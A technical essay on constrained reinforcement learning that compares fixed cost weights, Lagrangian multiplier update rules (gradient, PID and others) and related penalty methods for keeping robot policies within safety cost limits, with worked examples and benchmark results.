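A well-known theorem seems to contradict all this. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a weighted problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value when the weight is right. To state the result, define

$$D(w) = \max_\pi \big[\, J_r(\pi) - w\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

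$D(w)$ is the best weighted score plus the constant $wd$. For any $w \ge 0$, it is at least the best return possible within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has $J_c(\pi) - d \le 0$, so subtracting $w(J_c(\pi) - d)$ from its return cannot lower it. The duality gap is the lowest value of $D(w)$ over these weights minus that best return.

In the example, A contributes $4 + 2w$ and B contributes $10 - 2w$. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 1.5$, where both equal 7. The best return within the limit is also 7, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not toss coins, its best feasible policy would be C, with a return of 6, and the gap would be 1.

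Mixtures also close the gap in general. Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are linear in these shares. For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their shares, and therefore of their returns and costs. The best achievable return is then a concave function of the limit, so the front has no dents that a weighted sum would miss. The proof also requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. A limit of zero does not satisfy the second condition, because no policy has a negative cost.

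The theorem shows that two values are equal, but it does not guarantee that a learner trained with the best weight will return the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every constrained optimum maximises the weighted score at the best weight, but other policies may also maximise it. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained problem often needs a random one. When the constrained optimum has to be random, several policies must therefore tie for the highest weighted score, and nothing in that score leads a standard learner to the right one.

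### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that even the best weight can do little to identify the right policy. In their example, an agent moves between three regions, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$.

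The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability in every region. The agent then spends a third of its time in each region, which is optimal because the two requirements leave at most a third for $R_0$.

Now replace the requirements with weights. The agent earns 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. What it learns depends on the weights:

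- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can in $R_0$. It can't stay there, so this is half of the time, and the remaining half is too little to cover two thirds.
- If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent goes to $R_1$ and never leaves. If $\lambda_2$ is the larger, it does the same in $R_2$.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal.

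The best weights are therefore 1 and 1, and at these weights the reward contains no information about the task. Both the solution and staying in $R_1$ forever are among the optimal policies.

An agent can also solve the problem with memory instead of randomness. If it repeats the cycle $R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2, R_0$, it spends a third of its time in each region. It has to remember where it is in the cycle, because it leaves $R_0$ sometimes for $R_1$ and sometimes for $R_2$.

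### A two-state example

The monitoring problem has two requirements, but one is enough to cause the same trouble. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay or move right. On the right, it can only stay. Each move earns a task reward and a safety reward:

| Move | Task reward | Safety reward |
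|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay right | 1 | 1 |

Only the first step counts, and the expected safety reward must be at least 0. The agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and stays there with probability $p$. Its expected task reward is $\beta(1-p) + 1 - \beta$, and its expected safety reward is $\beta(p-1) + 1 - \beta$. The requirement therefore becomes

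$$p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

A higher $p$ lowers the task reward, so when $\beta$ is above one half, the best policy uses the smallest value allowed. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3 and earns 0.8 on average. Always moving right breaks the requirement, and always staying earns only 0.4. With a weight $w$ on the safety reward, moving right earns a combined reward of $1 - w$ and staying earns 0. The learner therefore always moves right when $w$ is below 1 and always stays when $w$ is above 1. When $w$ is exactly 1, every value of $p$ gives the same combined reward.

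The best action in the left state also depends on how often the agent starts there. At $\beta = 0.75$ the best $p$ is 2/3, although nothing about the left state has changed. The safety reward from safe starts on the right lets the agent be less safe on the left, which is hard to justify if each start involves different people.

Szepesvári calls the belief that using the best weight solves the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each of the three options equally often, Alice does equally well with any strategy, but Bob can exploit her unless she also plays all three equally often. In the constrained problem, the weight corresponds to Bob's strategy and the policy to Alice's. Many policies tie at the best weight, but the solution is a policy for which changing the weight would bring no gain.

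In a constrained problem with finitely many states and $n$ limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states, so one limit requires randomness in at most one state. Designers may object even to that, since a self-driving car's random decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. But if they ban randomness, they need a deterministic policy, and Szepesvári notes that checking whether any such policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

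### When the right policy is not even among the ties

In the examples so far, the right policy at least ties for the best score at one weight. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where it does not do so at any weight. The task is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises a loss of $\cos x$ while keeping a cost of $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. Increasing $x$ lowers the loss and raises the cost, so the solution is the largest $x$ allowed, $\arcsin \epsilon$. With a limit of 0.6, the solution is $x \approx 0.64$, where the loss is 0.8.

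The weighted version minimises $\cos x + w \sin x$, which is concave on this range, so its minimum is always at one end. Weights below 1 give $x = \pi/2$, where the cost of 1 exceeds the limit, and weights above 1 give $x = 0$, where the cost is 0 but the loss is the worst possible. At a weight of 1, both ends score 1, while the constrained solution scores $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The Lagrange multiplier at that solution is 0.75, but using it as the fixed weight gives $x = \pi/2$.

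Choosing $x = \pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and $x = 0$ otherwise would give an expected cost of 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.4, half the loss of the best single $x$. The front has a dent only because the problem does not allow such mixtures.

For neural-network policies, the question is therefore whether the network can represent the mixtures that the duality theorem relies on. Training is nearly always non-convex in the network's parameters, so the learner can get stuck at a poor policy, but this alone does not create a dent in the Pareto front. Dents arise when the set of policies is too narrow. Deterministic policies are the clearest case. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

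Commonly used random policies can have the same problem. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot steer left around a person half the time and right the other half, because a single bell-shaped distribution centred between the two puts most of its probability on driving straight ahead.

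Paternain and colleagues also bound the damage. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the duality gap is at most

$$(B_0 + \lambda B)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ is the largest task reward per step, $B$ is the largest reward or cost per step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With $B_0 = B = 1$, $\lambda = 1.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gap is at most 2.5, on a scale where the return can reach 100. They tested the effect on a grid where an agent could cross by a safe bridge or a shorter unsafe one. When they forced the policy to act identically across larger and larger blocks of cells, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

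Designers can restore the mixtures without a richer network by keeping two trained networks and choosing one at random before each trip. This removes the dent but brings back the trips that reach twice the limit.

### Charging only for the excess

One repair keeps the fixed weight but applies it only to the cost above the limit:

$$J_r(\pi) - \rho\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

In the example with A and B, any $\rho$ above 1.5 makes the even mixture the only optimal policy. Until the expected cost reaches 2, replacing A trips with B trips raises the return without a penalty. Beyond that point, each further unit of cost adds 1.5 to the return but incurs a penalty of $\rho$. The same change fixes the cosine example at any weight above 2 when the limit is 0.6. Ramirez and colleagues therefore exempt penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed weights.

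The penalty needs a kink at the limit. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally matches the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity. With the squared penalty, the mixture of A and B always exceeds the limit by $0.75/\rho$. But large weights amplify gradient noise and can make the policy too cautious. The excess is also hard to turn into a reward for individual steps because it depends on the average cost over many trips.

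*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested a kinked penalty on heating and cooling in simulated buildings. The controller planned each step with a model and either strictly enforced a comfortable temperature range or penalized each degree outside it by a fixed weight. In 30 training scenarios, the overall score with weights of 10,000 and 100,000 was within 0.2% of the strict version's. At 3,000, the loss of comfort was six times as large, and at 1,000 the controller practically stopped maintaining comfort.

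The threshold is the shadow price, the extra energy and carbon cost of providing slightly more comfort. It corresponds to the Lagrange multiplier and varies between buildings. The weight that did best in training, 10,000, scored 3.9% worse than the strict version on 48 new buildings. But when Chen and colleagues rescored the runs with comfort valued below its shadow price, a suitable penalty beat the strict version by up to 28%. A penalty suits someone willing to give up comfort at a known rate.

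They also trained a neural-network policy with a fixed penalty on discomfort. It never learned to meet the requirement, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price estimated from the planning controller. A policy trained with an automatically adjusted weight did learn to meet it, so a fixed weight may be too small for training a policy even when it is large enough for an exact optimiser.

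### Adding the weights to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by making the policy depend on the weights. During training, they draw many different weights and teach a single network the best behaviour for each. When the agent is in use, a simple rule keeps changing the weights, and the agent switches behaviour as they change. The weight on $R_1$ rises when the agent has spent too little time in $R_1$ and falls when it has spent more than enough.

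The same rule works for policies A and B. The weight starts at 0, and after each trip the rule adds half the difference between the trip's cost and the limit of 2. The first two trips follow B and raise the weight to 2. The third follows A and lowers it to 1, and from then on the robot alternates between B and A. Its average cost approaches 2 and its average return approaches 7, although no single trip has either value.

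Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this procedure meets every requirement in the long run and comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best average reward. Here $\eta$ is the step size of the weight update, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between a reward and its required level in one step. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement and that the agent follows the best policy for each weight. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

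The weights serve as a memory of past shortfalls, much like the agent's place in the six-step cycle. With a safety cost, a run of trips without contacts lowers the weight, and the robot then drives more dangerously until the average number of contacts rises to the limit. The method therefore suits requirements on long-run averages, such as wear on a motor, better than the safety of individual people.

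Alternatively, designers can save every policy that the changing weights produce and pick one at random for each trip. This gives the same long-run averages, but they have to store all of the networks. Averaging the networks' parameters would not give the same result.

### Adding accumulated cost to the state

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) instead adds the cost so far to the state, so the policy can become more careful as a trip approaches its limit. A trip whose total cost exceeds the limit loses $\lambda$ times that total, and all other trips keep their full return.

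This changes which policy scores highest. At a limit of 2, A scores 4, C scores 6 and B scores $10 - 4\lambda$. C is best once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, although no fixed weight on total cost selects it. The mixture of A and B scores $7 - 2\lambda$, because half of its trips incur the penalty. Compared with that mixture, the method gives up one point of expected return to keep every trip within the limit.

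Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite $\lambda$ gives the best policy that never exceeds the limit on any trip. A finite value is enough to satisfy the looser limit on expected cost:

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\phi^*}.$$

The numerator is the best return with no limit minus the best return when every trip must meet the limit. The denominator $\phi^*$ is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur on trips within the limit. In the example, this gives $(10 - 6)/(2 - 1.5) = 8$, far above the required value of 1. If C cost exactly 2, the denominator would be zero and the formula would give no finite value.

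*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, lists as an advantage that raising the penalty always leads to a feasible policy. Raising an ordinary fixed weight can do this too if the learner optimises perfectly, but in the example it leads to A, with a return of 4 instead of 6.

The new penalty makes learning harder in one respect. If each contact costs 1 and the limit is 2, the first two contacts bring no penalty, the third brings $3\lambda$, and the fourth brings only $\lambda$. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the whole past cost arrives in a single step, and the learner's estimate of future reward has to reproduce this jump.

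Jiang and colleagues tested two algorithms, Safe SAC and Safe DQN, on a grid with pits, where the agent could take a short, high-cost path or a long, safe one. Both met the expected-cost limit after about 1,000 episodes, while an established constrained method earned more reward but incurred more than twice the allowed cost. Safe SAC also rejects actions whose predicted total cost is too high, so its results do not test the penalty alone. Safe DQN relies only on the penalty and earned a similar reward, though it took longer. Both could exceed the limit while they learned, and the researchers acknowledge that the penalty's starting value and minimum may need tuning for each environment.

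### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Another way to reach a policy like C is to stop adding the objectives together. Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the larger result. With an ideal return of 10 and an ideal cost of 0, the score is

$$\max\big\{\,w_r\,(10 - J_r(\pi)),\;\; w_c\,J_c(\pi)\,\big\}.$$

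With $w_r = 0.4$ and $w_c = 0.6$, A and B both score 2.4, and C wins with a lower score of 1.6. The score depends only on the worse of the two shortfalls, so a balanced policy can win. A weighted sum instead lets a large gain on one objective make up for a large loss on the other, which favours extreme policies.

The method also breaks the ties between mixtures. If the robot may randomize, the even mixture of A and B scores 1.2 at the same weights, the lowest of any policy. Other weights select other mixtures. Qiu and colleagues prove in general that the right weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones, and can separate policies along a straight edge of the front where a weighted sum gives them all the same score.

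These advantages are harder to obtain in training. The larger of two expected totals is not a sum of rewards over steps, so an ordinary learner cannot maximise it directly. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem so that a learner can solve it with proven efficiency, but only for stochastic policies, and they leave deterministic ones as an open question. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that the method often produces noisy gradients and unstable training with deep networks. Their version smooths the maximum more when the objectives' gradients conflict and less when they agree. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version was the most robust of the methods it tested on fronts with deep dents. The ideal values are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate them during training.

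Results on small problems are mixed as well. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a learner with 11 sets of weights on a treasure-hunting task with a dented front. Both the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff score left large gaps in the front, while an algorithm that tracks sets of undominated policies missed only one solution. Even where fixed weights work, they do not specify a cost limit. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 give a cost of exactly 2 only because of the returns and costs of A and B, which a designer would not know before training.

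## Adjusting the weight on safety to meet a stated limit

A designer may know how many contacts per trip are acceptable without knowing which weight on cost would produce that number. A Lagrangian method takes the acceptable number as its input and changes the weight during training until the policy's cost matches it. It rewrites the constrained problem as

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

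The changing weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps. It runs the current policy for a batch of trips and averages their cost, then it updates the multiplier, and then an ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy a little on return minus $\lambda$ times cost. The simplest rule for the multiplier is the gradient update,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big\},$$

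where $\eta$ is a step size. In OpenAI's self-driving example, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Lagrangian methods therefore fall between making safety part of the objective and restricting the policy. Each policy update is as unconstrained as it would be with a fixed weight. The limit affects training only through the multiplier, which is adjusted after the robot has incurred the cost.

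### Why the cost overshoots

The robot that chooses between policies A and B before each trip shows the effect of this delay. Policy A earns a reward of 4 at no cost, and policy B earns 10 at a cost of 4. The cost limit is 2, and the right multiplier is 1.5. Suppose each policy update changes the expected cost by $1.5 - \lambda$, the step size $\eta$ is 1, and training starts at a cost of 1 with the multiplier already at 1.5.

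| Update | Cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | +1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The seventh update is identical to the first, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. At update 2 the cost is at the limit, but the multiplier is at its lowest because the robot was under the limit one update earlier, so the cost rises to 3. At update 5 the cost is at the limit again, but the multiplier is at its highest, so the cost falls to 1. The average cost over the cycle is 2, so the robot would appear to meet its limit if its cost rate were averaged over training, even though a third of its policies exceed the limit by 50%.

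Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, whose multiplier lagged its cost by about a quarter of a cycle. Their explanation treats training as motion. If $x$ stands for the policy's parameters, $f$ for the negative of return and $g$ for the excess cost, then for very small steps

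$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \eta\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The excess cost acts as the spring's pull, and $A$ acts as friction, which comes from the curvature of return and cost. In the example with A and B, return and cost are both straight lines, so there is no friction and the swings never die down.

A slower multiplier avoids the swings on a curved front, but it can leave the policy over the limit for much of training. Suppose the robot's return is $6x - x^2$ at cost $x$, the limit is 2, and training finds the best policy for each multiplier before changing it. Starting from a multiplier of 0, the costs are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. They approach the limit smoothly, but all four policies break it. Stooke and colleagues point out that proofs of convergence have relied on a multiplier that changes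 more slowly than the policy, which implies a long run of unsafe policies. Starting from a multiplier of 4 would give costs of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, all within the limit, but the designer would have to know that 4 is high enough.

### The Safety Gym comparison

Lagrangian methods became a standard baseline despite this behaviour, largely because of tests that Ray and colleagues ran in 2019. They trained five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds per task. Two were ordinary learners with no information about cost, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The other three were CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The scores below are relative to PPO.

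| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian agents came close to meeting the limit and CPO did not, which reversed the result of the original CPO experiments. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors that mattered more on these harder tasks. But they left out the learned failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017, and they tuned every algorithm by hand, so the comparison does not show how well CPO could have done.

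The Lagrangian agents also gave up much of their return for safety, achieving a quarter to a third of PPO's return overall and 5% or less on the tasks with a four-legged robot. Ray and colleagues still rank them ahead of CPO, although neither CPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian dominates the other on return and cost.

### Responding to the current cost and its trend

The gradient update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Engineers usually add two more terms, a proportional one that depends on the current error and a derivative one that depends on how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues apply all three to the multiplier:

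$$\lambda_k = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big\}.$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, $I_k = \max\{0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k\}$ is the running total, and $\partial_k = \max\{0, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})\}$ is the latest rise in cost. Each of the three constants, called gains, sets the strength of one term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to the gradient update.

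In the example with A and B, adding a proportional gain of $K_P = 1$ while keeping $K_I = 1$ makes the cost go 1, 2.5, 2.5, 2 and then stay at 2. The proportional term vanishes as soon as the cost equals the limit, so unlike the accumulated total, it does not carry the policy past the limit. In the equation of motion, it adds friction where the front supplies none. But a gain of $K_P = 2$ is too large, and the cost keeps swinging between 0.5 and 3, a wider range than without the proportional term.

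The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds the limit. At update 2 in the table, the cost is exactly at the limit, so the proportional term is zero. But the cost has just risen by 1, so a derivative gain of 1 would raise the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5 and stop the cost from rising for that update.

Stooke and colleagues found that the gradient update caused oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks, and that proportional control removed most of it. They scored each run by its final return and by the total amount by which its policies exceeded the limit during training. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to goals among obstacles, proportional control achieved combinations of high return and low excess that the gradient update could not match at any step size. Raising the step size alone also removes the swings in cost, but it lowers return.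 With a very large step size, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, which kept the robot from learning its task steadily.

Two other changes keep the multiplier's size from disrupting learning. The first divides the combined score by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. At $\lambda = 9$, for example, the weights become 0.1 on return and 0.9 on cost. The second rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. Without this rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 10 would require a multiplier ten times as large. In tests of the rescaled version, scaling rewards up or down by a factor of 10 barely changed the learning curves.

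Later tests have been less favourable to PID updates. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID and gradient updates, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to a goal, both earned the same return. The PID version had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but 1% of its trips had a cost of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for the gradient version.

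The gains may be part of the reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID control depends heavily on its gains and that good gains for one task rarely suit another. Their controller estimates the drift in cost that the multiplier doesn't cause and compensates for it. It also starts with a temporary limit equal to the current cost and tightens it gradually to $d$. On a task where a car pushes a box, PPO broke the limit 68% of the time during training with the gradient update, 62% with PID and 42% with the new controller. On a racing-car task, removing the gradual tightening raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, even though the tightening deliberately permits some violations at the start. The new controller is also sensitive to its settings. Changing one gain by a factor of 100 moved its violation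 rate on the racing-car task from 20% to 70%, although even 70% was below PID's 79%.

*CSPO* instead sets the strength of the proportional response automatically, from how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. Its effective multiplier is roughly

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max\{0,\, J_c(\pi) - d\}}{\lVert \nabla J_c(\pi) \rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the violation to remove in one step. Where cost is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. Where it is flat, the policy needs a stronger push. In the example with A and B, with $\alpha = 1$, the cost goes 1, 2, 3, 2 and then stays at 2. The recovery is immediate, but the cost still reaches 3, because the correction is zero until the policy breaks the limit.

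All of these rules use one multiplier for the whole problem, so they penalise a contact equally everywhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the stricter requirement that the robot be safe in every state. A single multiplier then tends to make it too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones, so they train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. On its own, this change worsens the oscillation, because when the network overshoots in one state it also raises the multiplier in similar states. To reduce the oscillation, they add a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect at once, and train the network towards calculated target values instead of by gradient ascent.

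### Penalties that act before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that Lagrangian methods deal with violations only after they happen, because a policy approaching the limit meets no penalty. That is exactly true only when the multiplier has fallen to zero, but even a positive multiplier does not grow as the policy nears the limit. Their method replaces the multiplier with a penalty that does. Its effective weight on cost is

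$$\lambda(\pi) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau\,(d - J_c(\pi))} & \text{if } d - J_c(\pi) \ge 1/\tau^2, \\[2ex] \tau & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how close the cost must be to the limit before the penalty becomes strong. With $\tau = 2$, the weight is 0.5 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.5 below. The weight reaches 2 when the cost is 0.25 below and stays at 2 for higher costs, even past the limit. A pure logarithmic penalty would keep growing and become infinite at the limit, which makes training unstable.

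Because the weight rises before the cost reaches the limit, the policy settles below the limit and gives up some return. In the example with A and B, the cost settles where the weight equals 1.5. With $\tau = 2$ this happens at a cost of 1.67, where the return is 6.5 instead of 7. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss from the penalty is at most $m/\tau$ for $m$ limits, and here the loss equals that bound, 0.5. Raising $\tau$ to 20 reduces the loss to 0.05, but the weight is then only 0.1 at a cost of 1.5 and climbs to 20 just before the limit, so the robot gets little early warning. With $\tau = 1$ the weight never exceeds 1, which is too little to keep the cost within the limit. The designer therefore needs some idea of the right multiplier here as well.

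Near the limit, the method also gives a bonus to actions with a large effect on cost, to encourage exploration. The bonus depends on the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises cost can receive as large a bonus as one that lowers it. The bonus also weakens the guarantee, because the bound on the loss grows with the largest possible bonus.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent.

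| Robot (cost limit) | Proactive method: return, cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342, 239 | 1,307, 259 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572, 313 | 2,785, 295 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752, 449 | 3,444, 467 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747, 432 | 3,303, 515 |

The proactive method met the limit on average in all four tasks, and the Lagrangian method in only one. An older logarithmic penalty got more reward than the proactive method on the last two robots, but did so by exceeding their limits. The comparison on these tasks did not include a PID multiplier, the obvious baseline for a method meant to prevent overshoot. Yang and colleagues also state that the gap in total violations between Lagrangian methods and their own, which has fewer, keeps growing as training continues. This cannot hold for every problem, because both totals are zero when the limit is so loose that no policy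 breaks it.

Another way to act early is to reward the robot for staying below the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, uses a bonus that turns smoothly into a penalty at the limit. If $y = J_c(\pi) - d$ is the excess, the penalty is $\eta y$ above the limit and $\eta\alpha(e^{y/\alpha} - 1)$ below it, where $\eta$ is now a fixed penalty factor. The second expression is negative, so it acts as a bonus, and it levels off as the cost falls. If it didn't level off, the robot could get more reward by being extremely cautious than by reaching its goal.

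The penalty factor must be at least as large as the right multiplier. With $\eta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the example with A and B settles at a cost of about 1.86. This leaves little of the allowance unused, but the factor of 2 works only because the right multiplier is 1.5.

### Comparing update rules with a full sweep of weights

Spoor and colleagues compared automatic updates with a fixed weight chosen by exhaustive search. They used four navigation and four speed-limit tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark in the style of Safety Gym. On each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, using ten seeds per weight, then compared the best fixed weight with the gradient and PID updates at two cost limits. The whole study, revised in March 2026, took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

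The fronts had different shapes:

- On PointCircle1, where a simple robot moves in a circle, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then flattens. Limits below 20 are expensive and limits above it cost little.
- On PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons, the front is close to a straight line, so each unit of cost is worth about the same amount of return everywhere.
- On the Hopper speed task, the front is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

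The Hopper front is odd, because perfect training with truly fixed weights would find only the convex hull, where the slope never increases with cost. Smoothing, imperfect training and large differences between seeds may all contribute. The weights were also not strictly fixed, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient using Stooke and colleagues' method, which changes the relative weight of return and cost during training. The fronts therefore show the best trade-offs that this training procedure found, and early tests with a different learning algorithm produced different fronts.

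No update rule won throughout. Some of the results, with return first and cost second, were:

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |
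| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089, 284 | 2,940, 315 | 3,366, 387 |

Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the PID update in six and the fixed weight in two. No method met the limit in the remaining combination, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25. The gradient update met the limit most often, with an average cost within it in 12 combinations, compared with nine for each of the other methods. In the other four, its average cost exceeded the limit by at most 11%.

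PID's worst miss was far larger. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, its return was more than three times that of the other methods, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Its low gains are a likely cause. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. If the cost stays 17.5 above the limit and the multiplier is updated every 20,000 steps, that integral gain adds only about 3 to the multiplier over the whole run. The step size they list for the gradient update is 350 times as large as either gain, and Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The study therefore shows how badly a sluggish controller can perform, but it provides little evidence about PID control with well-chosen gains.

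The fixed weights did poorly even though they were chosen after a full sweep of the same task. The weight chosen for a cost of 25 on PointCircle1 gave a cost of 4.8, and the weight chosen for a cost of 400 on the Ant task gave 506. Results also varied so much between seeds that a method with a safe average could still produce unsafe runs. On the Ant task with a limit of 25, the standard deviation of the fixed weight's return was about 6,700.

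### Should the designer choose a limit or a trade-off?

OpenAI argues for limits on the grounds that designers should pick outcomes and let algorithms find the trade-offs that achieve them. Ray and colleagues add that limits fit the aim of safety engineering, which is to keep a system away from hazards. They also expect a separate cost function to carry over between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This last argument supports measuring cost separately from reward but does not require a limit, and Ray and colleagues accept that it applies equally to multi-objective methods.

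Ray and colleagues justify the limit by claiming that safety saturates. This is plausible for a motor already well below its maximum temperature, but much less so for contacts with people, where 0.02 per trip is better than 0.1 even if 0.1 is the agreed limit. A Lagrangian method treats both cases the same way and lowers the multiplier whenever the cost is below the limit. Ray and colleagues do not apply the principle consistently. If two agents meet the limit and earn the same return, Ray and colleagues rank the one with the lower cost rate during training higher, because they hold that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

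Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty turns a requirement not to exceed a limit into a preference that enough task performance can outweigh. Compliance must then be checked after training, when it is tempting to accept a small violation in exchange for better performance. They also argue from examples in which no fixed weight gives the right solution.

Their practical objection is that finding the right weight takes extra training runs. A search over weights needed five runs to produce an acceptable classifier with at least half of its connections removed, while a constrained method needed one. The constrained method made each run only 2% slower in that setting and 5% slower in another. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, where the difference could matter more because a robot that trains in the real world goes through another set of collisions for each weight tried.

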